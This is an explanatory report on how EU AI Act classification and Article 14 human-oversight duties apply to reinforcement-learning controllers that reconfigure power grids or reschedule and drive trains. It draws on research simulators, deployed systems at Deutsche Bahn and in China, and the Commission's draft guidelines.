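# Human override of reinforcement-learning controllers in power grids and railways under the EU AI Act

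## Learned controllers and their supervisors in power grids and railways

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, usually in a simulator that scores the results. Engineers have used it to train programs that redirect power flows in an electricity grid or reorder late trains. A learned controller is a control system whose decision rule comes from such training. Its supervisor is the person who oversees it, who may be a grid operator, train dispatcher, driver or remote operator. An override is the supervisor's decision to disregard, replace or reverse the controller's output. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. How far this requirement applies to grids and railways depends on what each system does there.

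### State, action, reward and policy

The state is what the controller can observe of the physical system at a given moment, and the action is what it does next. The reward is a number computed from the result. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, write the aim of training as a search for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps:

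$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, and R is the reward. Because the sum runs over all H steps, an action that looks poor at step 1 can still be the right one if it leads to a large enough reward at step 20.

A grid operator can relieve an overloaded power line by changing the routes available to the current. Electricity spreads over every available path according to the electrical properties of the lines, so the operator cannot simply send less of it down one line. Inside a substation, lines, generators and consumers connect to metal bars called busbars, and moving some of those connections from one busbar to another changes the routes. This is called a topology action. It costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive.

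Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, trained a controller to reconfigure substations on a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller receives 324 numbers as its state, including voltages, power flows and the loading of each line. At each five-minute step it can choose one of 112 substation configurations, and choosing the one already in place changes nothing. The reward rises as the lines gain spare capacity and stops accumulating if the grid collapses. The policy is a small neural network, and the researchers let it act only when some line had passed 95% of its limit. If a line reaches 97%, for example, the network might give a high probability to splitting a nearby substation, which would move part of the flow to a parallel route.

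Suppose two late trains approach a junction at the same time. The state holds the positions, delays and onward timetables of nearby trains, the action is the order in which the two go through, and the reward might be minus the total minutes of delay across all trains at their next stations. If train A is six minutes late and train B four, a rule of thumb such as "the later train goes first" sends A through first, even when an oncoming train is waiting for B at the far end of a single-track section and holding B back would delay that third train and perhaps a fourth. A policy trained on thousands of such situations in simulation can learn this pattern without anyone writing it down. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* describes a train that leaves late because a school class boards slowly, and then reaches a single-track section at the same time as another train. The company's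 software works out which should go first, and the dispatcher can play the consequences forward like a video clip before deciding.

### Operating limits and the layers already in place

Current heats a power line, making it expand and sag. The line's thermal limit is the current it can carry without exceeding its temperature rating. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues note in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that operators use separate thresholds for instantaneous and short-duration currents, so a modest overload leaves some time to act. The test grid above uses a simplified version of this. A line carrying more than 150% of its thermal limit trips (disconnects) immediately, while a smaller overload can last ten minutes before the line trips. A tripped line stays out for fifty minutes, and its flow shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload.

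To keep one failure from cascading, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. They therefore have to assess both the current grid and every grid that a single failure could produce. A topology action can keep the current grid within its limits but break the N-1 rule, for instance by splitting a substation so that a town depends on a single line. Subramanian and colleagues left N-1 analysis out of their study, so its results cover only the easier task of managing the grid as it stands.

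The corresponding work on railways is rescheduling, in which dispatchers change a train's speed, path or platform when a delay or defect disrupts the timetable. On a dense network, a local change can affect trains far away. Automatic train operation is a separate function that drives an individual train, accelerating, coasting and braking to a stop according to a plan. The industry classifies it by grade of automation. At grade 2, a driver stays in the cab and takes over in a disruption. At grade 3, no driver sits at the front, but staff remain on board. At grade 4, the train can run without staff on board.

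Beneath these tasks lie older automatic devices, most of them far simpler than any learned controller.

| Layer | What it does | Who is responsible | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays (grid) | Open a circuit breaker, often within a fraction of a second, when measurements indicate a fault | Protection engineers, who choose the settings beforehand | Settings and fault records; the grid operator gets an alarm after the trip |
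| Grid control room | Keeps flows and voltages within limits by switching and by changing generation | Grid operator | Line loadings, voltages, breaker positions, forecasts, simulation results |
| Interlocking (rail) | Locks points and signals so that conflicting routes cannot be open together | Signaller | Track diagram with occupied sections, points and signals |
| Train protection | Compares a train's movement with what it has permission to do, and brakes if necessary | Driver | Signals or a cab display, with warnings |
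| Rail control centre | Decides the order and routes of trains | Dispatcher | Train positions, delays, expected conflicts |

A learned controller for grid topology or train rescheduling belongs in the control room or control centre, above the relays, interlocking and train protection. If the interlocking is working, a bad choice at a junction only delays trains by minutes. But grid relays protect equipment, and a relay that correctly trips an overloaded line can leave the rest of the grid worse off.

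Operators in both grid and rail control rooms work under time pressure. Grid engineers mostly explore remedies by hand, checking each in a simulation. Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide" for every remedy, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If a line will trip in ten minutes and the switching takes three, the operator has seven minutes to decide. Rail operators must decide within minutes in an emergency, but may have a few hours when rerouting trains around an obstruction.

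Responsibility on the railway is also split. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) distinguishes the infrastructure company's dispatchers, who set the order of all trains on the network, from the train company's dispatchers, who look after its own trains, vehicles, staff and connections. A signaller checks that the dispatcher's decision is safe and carries it out; the dispatchers don't move the points themselves.

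### What a learned policy changes for its supervisor

A supervisor can understand a relay from its settings. More complex conventional software may also surprise its users, but its goal and limits are written down. This difference from learned controllers has already influenced one design. Hannah Richta, who heads the algorithms department for operations at Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, describes the company's dispatching assistant, ADA-PMB, in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (2025). DB InfraGO must prove that the assistant treats competing train operators alike, and it put mathematical optimisation at the core largely so that it could show the German network regulator how the assistant works.

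No such document exists for a trained network. The network in the 14-substation example is small by current standards, but its stated dimensions imply about 220,000 adjustable weights, none of which corresponds to a rule that an operator could look up. The supervisor can watch what the network does in a given case and simulate other cases, but cannot tell from the weights what it will do tomorrow.

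What it does tomorrow also depends on what it met in training. Subramanian and colleagues trained their controller on a single week of simulated operation, chosen because it had the worst overload. The controller then found a way through 965 of 1,000 test weeks, against 297 for a grid left in its normal configuration. Training on other weeks could give drastically lower success rates. (The 965 is generous in another way: a week counted as solved if any one of at least 14 attempts succeeded, a fair yardstick for a tool that proposes options and a poor one for a controller acting alone.)

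Learned controllers can also perform worse on a real plant than in simulation. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a learned controller beat a rule-based one over 90 simulated days, with operating costs of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. Over three days on the real plant, it cost slightly more to run than the rule-based controller, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and did worse on security of supply, at 3.5 kelvin against 1.1 on a measure where lower is better. The trial was short and an industrial energy plant is not a transmission grid, but the learned controller lost its advantage even though the simulator had been carefully calibrated.

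Some evidence suggests that learned controllers can tolerate errors in the models they are trained on. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained voltage controllers on grid models with errors of up to 20% in the line data, then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still corrected the voltages, but were less effective at limiting losses. Another controller, trained on a model of the New England grid, coped with ten combinations of outages absent from its training. These results are encouraging for moderate errors of a known kind, but they all come from simulation, and nobody can list beforehand every way a real grid will differ from its model.

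The third difference, which follows from the sum in the formula, is that a learned policy may choose an action for effects that arrive hours later. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) shows this on part of the 110-kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands, in a near-future scenario with much more solar power. The software could reconfigure seven substations. Changing one substation gives about 200 possible topologies, two about 15,000 and three about 600,000, which is too many to check one by one at a second each while the operator waits. A "greedy" controller that picked the best single change at each moment reduced the overloads but could not remove them. The learned controller removed them all by reconfiguring two or three substations over the day.

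No single change was enough in that case, so a supervisor who judges the first switching operation by the line loadings just after it may see little reason for it and cancel it, along with the rest of the plan. Experience will not always help. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method's main advantage as its ability to find cheap actions that human dispatchers do not know or are not used to. When deciding whether to cancel an unfamiliar action, the supervisor may be unable to tell whether it is a discovery or a mistake.

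### Grid2Op, Flatland and AI4REALNET

Most research on such controllers for grids uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. It computes power flows step by step, applies thermal limits and ends the run if the grid collapses. RTE used it for a series of public competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The winning entries combined learned policies with expert rules and brute-force simulation of candidate actions. Viebahn and colleagues report that, as of 2022, even the best failed in over 30% of the test scenarios. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) also tests its controllers in Grid2Op, on grids of up to 59 lines and for at most 200 time steps per run.

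Flatland, the railway counterpart, is an open-source simulator that originated at SBB, the Swiss Federal Railways. It reduces a network to a grid of cells, each with room for one train. At every step the controller directs each train to move on, turn or stop, while random breakdowns block the track. Flatland represents decisions about which train goes first much better than it represents braking physics or the rules of a real signalling system.

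Both simulators serve AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management. CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations* describes the project's aims as developing methods for AI that assists human operators, for humans and AI to learn from each other, and for autonomous AI under human supervision, and validating them in six industry use cases. INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, coordinates the project, and the partners include RTE, the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, Deutsche Bahn, SBB, the Portuguese air traffic service and several universities. According to Bessa, in *AINETUS*, the project has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its grid assistant connects learned controllers in Grid2Op to a screen that shows the operator risks and suggestions, and the project planned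 to integrate the parts on a computer at RTE in April 2026.

### What is in use

A system described as "AI" in a press release may not have learned its policy by reinforcement. The best-documented grid controller that did is in Jiangsu province, China. A State Grid research institute in California, which had called its earlier design for learned grid control "Grid Mind", installed a prototype in the provincial control centre in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the prototype read the state of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang every five minutes and calculated voltage settings for 12 generators. Over six weeks, it gave valid settings for 99.41% of 7,249 recorded grid states, fully resolved the voltage violations in 1,014 of the 1,019 states that had them, and cut transmission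 losses by 3.6% on average.

Those figures come from calculations on recorded states, in which the operators' own power-flow program computed what each setting would have done. They probably overstate the controller's performance, because the team seems to have duplicated the records before shuffling them into training and test sets. If so, most test cases had a copy in the training data. A pilot in which the controller's commands would switch real equipment in a small zone was under way in 2020, but its outcome does not appear to have been published.

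More recent Chinese systems are in daily use, though the reports on them do not mention reinforcement learning. In Hangzhou, an "AI dispatcher" plans how to shift load between substations, and human dispatchers then issue the orders. The shift leader says this saves at least half an hour over planning by hand (张, 张 and 张, 2026, *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*). Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a platform that since July has handled forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydro, wind and solar power in Sichuan. In Japan, Chubu Electric has run AI-assisted voltage control since May 2023. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, explain that engineers calculated the best settings for a year of past grid data and then trained the model to reproduce them, so it learned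 from worked answers rather than by trial and error.

European railways are further along. Deutsche Bahn's KI Dispo uses deep reinforcement learning, trained in a simulation of the network, and by 2025 it was advising dispatchers at the company's regional train operator in Stuttgart and Munich. Dispatchers decide whether to follow its proposals, and the company stressed in a 2024 presentation that they keep full authority to act. Deutsche Bahn says the tool has absorbed delays of up to eight minutes in Stuttgart but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure.

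ADA-PMB, the infrastructure company's assistant, is easily confused with KI Dispo. It uses machine learning only to speed up its optimiser, but there are better data on how people respond to its advice. In slides for a railway colloquium, Richta (2025) reports that staff followed 7,183 of its recommendations around Frankfurt and did not follow 3,048. Where no dispatcher watches a stretch of line, the advice goes straight to the signaller, so the software's supervisor can change within a few kilometres.

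SBB's work with learned dispatching in AI4REALNET and Flatland is research in simulation, and the more ambitious work at Deutsche Bahn is also still confined to simulation. *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025), from the company's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, presents a model that generates detailed train schedules and was trained with many learning agents acting side by side. The programme is developing such methods for a traffic management system that exists as a prototype covering a small section of network. Digitale Schiene Deutschland plans to have the system control the main S-Bahn line through Stuttgart from 2029, directing trains that drive themselves at grade of automation 2, with a driver in the cab.

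## Deciding whether the AI Act's oversight duties apply

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A company with a learned controller therefore has to classify the controller before it can know whether the Act requires an override. Responsibility for classification falls first to the provider, which is whoever develops the system and markets it or puts it into service. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. A grid company that trains a controller for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

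An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. Article 6(2) covers a closed list of uses in Annex III, from school admissions to electricity supply. Grids come under Annex III and main-line railways under Annex I. As a result, the oversight duties in Article 14 apply directly to a high-risk grid controller but can apply to a high-risk rail controller only through railway legislation.

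The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives the most detailed guidance on both routes. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments until 23 July. In September, the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page on its help site, the AI Act Service Desk, still presented the text as a draft, and no final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. Some of the draft's dates and article lists are now wrong because it predates amendments that the EU adopted in July.

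### What counts as a safety component

A policy trained by reinforcement learning easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machines that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The provider must then establish the system's intended purpose. The European Commission considers sales brochures, contracts and technical documentation as well as the manual. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help the provider if the rest of the material promotes them.

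For both grids and railways, the classification then depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both tests and added that a component fulfils a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property.

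The Omnibus also added a rule and an exception to Article 6. Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission had already illustrated this distinction in its draft. Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that schedules the heating is not, because a malfunction would only leave the household cold or with a higher bill.

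These amendments apply from different dates, because the Act starts chapter by chapter. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Provision | Content after the Omnibus | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(14) | Definition of a safety component, now with the meaning of "safety function" | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 6(1a) and (1b) | Exclusion for pure optimisation, and the exception for dangerous failures | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
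| Article 2(2) | List of the few articles that apply to railways and other sectors in Annex I, Section B | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 60a | Option for member states to allow real-world tests in those sectors | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 102 to 110 | Changes that the AI Act makes to other EU laws, including the rail directive | 27 July 2026 |

### Electricity grids

Annex III, point 2, lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission interprets electricity supply to include transmission, distribution, generation, storage and demand response, so a learned controller that redirects power flows concerns electricity supply.

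The draft also limits high-risk status to systems for use by a company that a member state has identified as a critical entity under Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the EU law on the resilience of essential services. Identical controllers could therefore fall under different rules if one is run by a national transmission operator on the list and the other by a small municipal distributor that is not. This condition is the Commission's interpretation. The Act itself takes only the definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, which covers assets and networks necessary for an essential service.

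A supplier may not know which of its customers are on the list, since that information can be confidential. The Commission says the supplier can build to the high-risk requirements anyway, or the customer can demand compliance in its tender without explaining why. A supplier whose product is aimed at transmission operators would be unwise to count on selling only to companies outside the list.

#### The dispute over direct protection

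It is harder to decide whether the controller is a safety component. In its chapter on products, the Commission presents the two tests of Article 3(14) as alternatives. In its chapter on critical infrastructure, it applies a narrower test, requiring that the system directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It lists six qualifying functions, including detecting dangerous situations, preventing or limiting physical harm, and supervising another safety system. It excludes systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise. A controller meant to run the grid cheaply would therefore pass the test in the products chapter if its failure could endanger people, but could still fail the test in the infrastructure chapter.

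Recital 55 of the AI Act gives the narrow reading some support. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description well, but a controller that reconfigures substations all day fits it poorly, and more so the more a control room depends on it. The narrow reading also avoids classifying every load-forecasting system as high-risk, which a looser test would do because almost any control-room software could contribute to a blackout by failing.

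The enacted text nevertheless supports the broader reading. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot remove one of its two tests, and guidelines rank below both recitals and articles. Article 6(1b) is also newer than the draft guidelines, and its failure test covers "AI systems" without limiting them to products. However, the Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility that a failure will put someone in danger.

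The draft is inconsistent about direct protection. It includes a traffic control system that gives some road users priority over others, and a key advantage of that system is better traffic flow. The Commission includes it partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock, block ambulances and make accidents more likely. The draft also includes a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges, although it says the bridge can be managed without the detector. Yet it excludes a road maintenance tool partly because the road system can function without it.

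It remains unclear how far a loss of electricity counts as danger to people. In one example from the Commission's draft, a forecasting tool's errors can affect grid stability and disturb the supply, but the tool is not classed as high-risk because its link to harm is indirect. Yet according to the same draft, Annex III covers critical infrastructure because failures could endanger life and health on a large scale. A long blackout plainly does this, for example by endangering patients who depend on ventilators at home.

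#### Two answers on anomaly detection

The draft's examples for electricity make this worse, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* repeats them. One system in scope detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. The systems out of scope include one that detects anomalies and warns the control room of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads, and another that detects anomalies for a human operator to check.

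The distinction between live operation and later analysis explains why a tool whose output guides future improvements is out of scope, but not why the outage warning is, since the warning is live. The word "critical" doesn't explain the difference either, because switching loads to prevent an outage is a decision about load distribution and grid stability. The Commission says it excluded the warning tool because it is one precaution among several, operation does not depend on it, and it only adds to the operator's options. The same could be true of the tool that is in scope. Until the Commission revises one of these entries, both a provider and the authority that checks its work can find an example to support whichever answer they prefer.

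#### Exceptions under Article 6(3)

If the controller is a safety component, Article 6(3) still exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. It covers four kinds of task, and the European Commission interprets all of them strictly:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming fault reports by type
- improving the result of a finished human activity, such as flagging an error in a completed switching plan without proposing a substantially different one
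- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, after the human assessment is complete
- preparing for an assessment, such as retrieving the operating rules for a substation

A learned controller that proposes a particular topology action meets none of the conditions for this exception. The Commission explicitly says that a tool that produces a specific recommendation plays a decisive role and is more than preparatory. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect. A provider that relies on it must document its assessment beforehand and register the system in an EU database.

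Adding a person who confirms every action does not take a system out of the high-risk class. As the Commission points out, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be the reason a system falls outside the class. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. This is hard to reconcile with the outage-warning example, which the Commission excludes partly because the tool doesn't act by itself.

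### Railways

Annex III, point 2, lists road traffic but not railways. The European Commission's online overview page, *AI Act*, gives "transport" as an example of critical infrastructure, but the law's wording is narrower. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act and reviews the list every year, so it could add railways later.

Railway controllers can currently be classed as high-risk through Annex I, Section B, which includes Directive (EU) 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system. Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by that directive, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an independent body. The exceptions in Article 6(3) do not apply. Because the directive excludes metros and trams, a reinforcement-learning controller that drives trains on an underground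 line appears to fall outside this route, even though driverless trains are most common on such lines.

A rail system that meets both conditions is high-risk, but little of the AI Act applies to it. Under Article 2(2), as amended, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to the sectors in Section B. Article 14, on human oversight, is not among them. Its requirements are supposed to reach rail through Article 106, which amends the rail directive. When the Commission adopts delegated or implementing acts on AI safety components under that directive, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15), including those on human oversight. The obvious place for these requirements is the technical specifications for interoperability, the detailed rules that trains and track equipment must meet.

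The phrase "take into account" lets the Commission adapt the wording to railways. The amendment also covers only some of the duties. It leaves out the duties of deployers, which are in Section 3 of the same chapter, so Article 106 does not oblige the Commission to copy into rail law the rule that a company must assign competent people to oversight.

In July 2026 the legislature wrote in recital 27 of the Omnibus that the sector laws "will, in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. It named no rail act that already does so and set no date for one. But for machinery, which the Omnibus moved into the same Section B, it required the Commission to adopt matching rules that apply by 2 August 2028. A railway company therefore has to check the current technical specifications, because a revision could introduce an oversight duty without further change to the AI Act.

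Railways may start applying Article 14 sooner through trials. Under Article 60a, a member state can let providers test high-risk AI in real rail operation to check whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. The provider must agree a test plan with the competent authority. These tests must meet most of the conditions that Article 60 sets for other sectors, including oversight by qualified people, but not the requirement that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The Omnibus does not explain this omission, but the reason may be that a train's movement cannot be undone.

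### Four systems classified

Suppose a transmission company on its government's list of critical entities buys a topology recommender, which proposes switching operations and leaves the operator to carry them out. Because it is an AI system used in electricity supply, whether it is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. If the provider sells it as a way to reduce payments to power stations for changing their output, its purpose is optimisation. If the provider markets it as a way to prevent overloads that damage lines, its purpose looks protective. The classification also depends on what happens when the recommender fails. The operator can reject a bad proposal, and the protection relays would still trip an overloaded line. The Commission tells providers to consider such backups, so under the draft a recommender sold to cut costs is probably not high-risk. That conclusion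 is less certain under the enacted failure test, because an operator with only a few minutes to decide may miss a plausible mistake, and the relays protect equipment, not the supply. If the recommender is a safety component, Article 6(3) will not exempt it.

A controller that switches the lines itself is much harder to keep out of the high-risk class. In the closest example in the draft, the Commission includes a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights, but excludes traffic analysis that does not directly trigger any change. A wrong switching operation can start a cascade of line trips even if every relay works correctly, and a widespread blackout endangers people. The controller therefore meets the failure test and is high-risk on the better reading of the Act, even if the provider argues that it only optimises and that independent relays protect the equipment. None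 of the exceptions fits because the controller acts on its own decisions, so Article 14 applies directly.

A company can also turn the recommender into a switching controller by connecting its output to the circuit breakers. This changes the system's intended purpose, and if the result is high-risk, the company takes on a provider's duties under Article 25(1). The original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to change its system into a high-risk one. The company would not avoid these duties by calling the recommender and an AI system that carries out its proposals separate products, because the Commission assesses a combined system as a whole.

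The train rescheduling tool, such as Deutsche Bahn's KI Dispo, is the simplest of the four. It is outside Annex III, which does not name railways. Under Annex I, it fails the first condition because its purpose is punctuality and the interlocking keeps a bad proposal from causing anything worse than delay. The Commission does not count minor service degradation as endangerment. The tool would probably fail the second condition too, since the independent assessments under the rail directive concern physical parts of the system, such as vehicles and signalling equipment, more than traffic management. It is therefore not high-risk, even if it sends its decisions straight to the interlocking without a dispatcher. The answer would change if the tool took over a protective task, such as keeping trains away from people working on the track.

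Software that decides which trains go first is generally not high-risk, though, oddly, software that does the same for cars at a junction can be. The interlocking explains part of this difference, but another part exists only because the legislature wrote "road traffic".

Whether the oversight duties apply to a learned train-driving controller depends on what else protects the train. The European Commission's examples of rail safety components include an on-board AI system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. A controller that only accelerates, coasts and brakes to follow a timetable has a different purpose. At grade of automation 2, with a driver in the cab and separate train protection, its provider could argue that a failure would not endanger anyone. The provider would need evidence about each kind of failure, since train protection may not detect a person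 on the track or a stop at the wrong place along a platform. At grade 4, with no staff on board, a controller that must also detect obstacles or decide when it is safe to depart is a safety component under either test. Vehicles and on-board signalling need independent assessment, so the second condition is also met.

The controller that replaces the train driver is high-risk, but Article 14 does not bind its provider directly. Existing rail safety law does, as do any requirements the Commission adds to it. Article 4, which the Omnibus softened into a duty to support staff in learning about AI, applies to the rescheduling tool, as it does to AI systems generally. Oddly, Article 2(2) leaves Article 4 out of its short list of provisions that apply to the driving controller, so read literally, Article 4 does not cover that system.

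### Dates and systems already in use

Article 14 applies to high-risk grid controllers from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the Act first provided. For systems under Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In rail, the classification starts on that date, but the oversight duties apply only once the sector's own rules include them. The EU postponed both dates largely because the technical standards that providers could use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management, and that the others were still in development.

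Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For grids, that date is now 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft still gives 2 August 2026, the date that applied before the Omnibus. The design-change rule is difficult to apply to a learned controller because its operator may want to retrain it whenever the grid changes.

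According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption also covers the type and model, not just the individual installation. If a supplier lawfully installs its first switching controller in November 2027, it can still sell that model in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Suppliers therefore have a reason to put a first unit into service before the deadline.

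As an exception, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many European grid companies are wholly or partly state-owned, and Article 111 does not specify whether such a company counts as a public authority. The answer could determine whether the oversight duties start to apply to a controller installed before December 2027 in 2030 or only when its design next changes significantly.

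## What the oversight duties require of suppliers and operators

The Omnibus postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. The article is short and mostly about design. It sets no maximum response time or minimum number of operators for grid companies, and the only quantity in it is the two people who must separately confirm a biometric identification. The article also matters to rail companies because the European Commission must take it into account when it writes AI rules for their sector.

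### Article 14 at the control desk

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use, aided by a suitable interface. A topology controller may be running at three in the morning, when the only operator on shift is also dealing with a transformer fault. An interface that only the engineer who trained the policy can understand would be useless to that operator, however much data it displays.

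Human oversight under Article 14(2) is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to save money or time. The risks include those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, covers use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider therefore has to consider that operators might leave a controller running through a maintenance outage that its instructions exclude, or that two controllers in neighbouring grids might keep reacting to each other's switching.

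Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. Point (a) is to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The operator of a topology controller needs to know whether it checks the N-1 rule before switching, which seasons and outages its training covered, and what it does when a measurement is missing. The controller that Subramanian and colleagues trained did not account for the N-1 rule, and an operator who didn't know this could mistake a risky proposal for a safe one. Monitoring also requires a display that shows whether the controller is active and what it has just done. A driver in the cab of a self-driving train needs the same information, starting with whether the train is driving itself.

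Point (b) requires that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Taken alone, it doesn't oblige a provider to show that operators reject bad proposals. It does single out systems that give recommendations, so the duty is no lighter for a recommender because a human makes the final decision.

Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. "Open the coupler at substation 4" is easy to read but hard to interpret, because its benefit may come only two steps later. The operator needs to know the expected loading of the critical lines after this step, which steps should follow, and what will probably happen if they reject the action. A dispatcher needs similar information about a proposed train order, and Deutsche Bahn's preview of the consequences is one way to provide it. The article mentions interpretation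 tools only as an example of what to take into account, so a provider could plausibly rely on a good simulator alongside the controller without explaining the neural network itself.

#### Disregard, override, reverse

Under point (d), the supervisor must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An operator disregards a recommender's proposal by not carrying it out, which takes no special equipment. To override a controller that switches lines by itself, the operator's command must take precedence and remain in force, because a controller that reads the grid again five minutes later may repeat the action that the operator has just undone. Reversing an action means switching back, but returning the busbar connections to their old positions may not restore the grid's earlier condition, because a line that tripped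 in the meantime is still out. On the railway, a dispatcher can swap the order of two trains at a junction only until one of them has entered it.

Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, argues in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* that the options in point (d) are alternatives, so not every output must be reversible. If the ability to disregard, override or reverse were a separate requirement, the Act would in effect ban AI systems with irreversible outputs, which many high-risk systems have, including those in critical infrastructure. Where nobody can undo an output, the supervisor must be able to decide, before the effects occur, not to use the system. On this reading, a person must also examine each action beforehand, since otherwise nobody would know when to refuse.

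The wording supports reading the options as alternatives, because "or" joins them. The lack of a reversal condition for real-world rail tests supports the same reading. Requiring advance review of every action is harder to accept for grids. Wojdyło concedes that such review may prove very difficult for systems that manage critical infrastructure. It would rule out controllers that have to act within seconds. A less drastic solution is for operators to decide beforehand where or when the controller may not act, for example by excluding a substation during maintenance or switching the controller off before a storm. That is still a decision "not to use" the system in a particular situation. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this for an action that could black out a city.

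#### Stopping in a safe state

Under point (e), the supervisor must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A safe state is one in which the physical system can remain without added danger once the controller is interrupted. A train is usually safe when stopped with its brakes on, but not in a smoke-filled tunnel. When a topology controller halts, electricity keeps flowing, and the danger afterwards depends on how the grid is connected at that moment and on who or what takes over.

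Read literally, point (e) requires only the AI system to halt safely. A provider could comply with a switch that shuts the software down cleanly but leaves the operator with an overloaded line and no plan. This would defeat the purpose in Article 14(2), and an assessor should not accept it.

### How far the duty goes

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. A controller that switches lines by itself in a national grid needs more oversight than one that only recommends actions in a small regional grid. If an update gives a controller more autonomy, the provider has to reconsider the measures.

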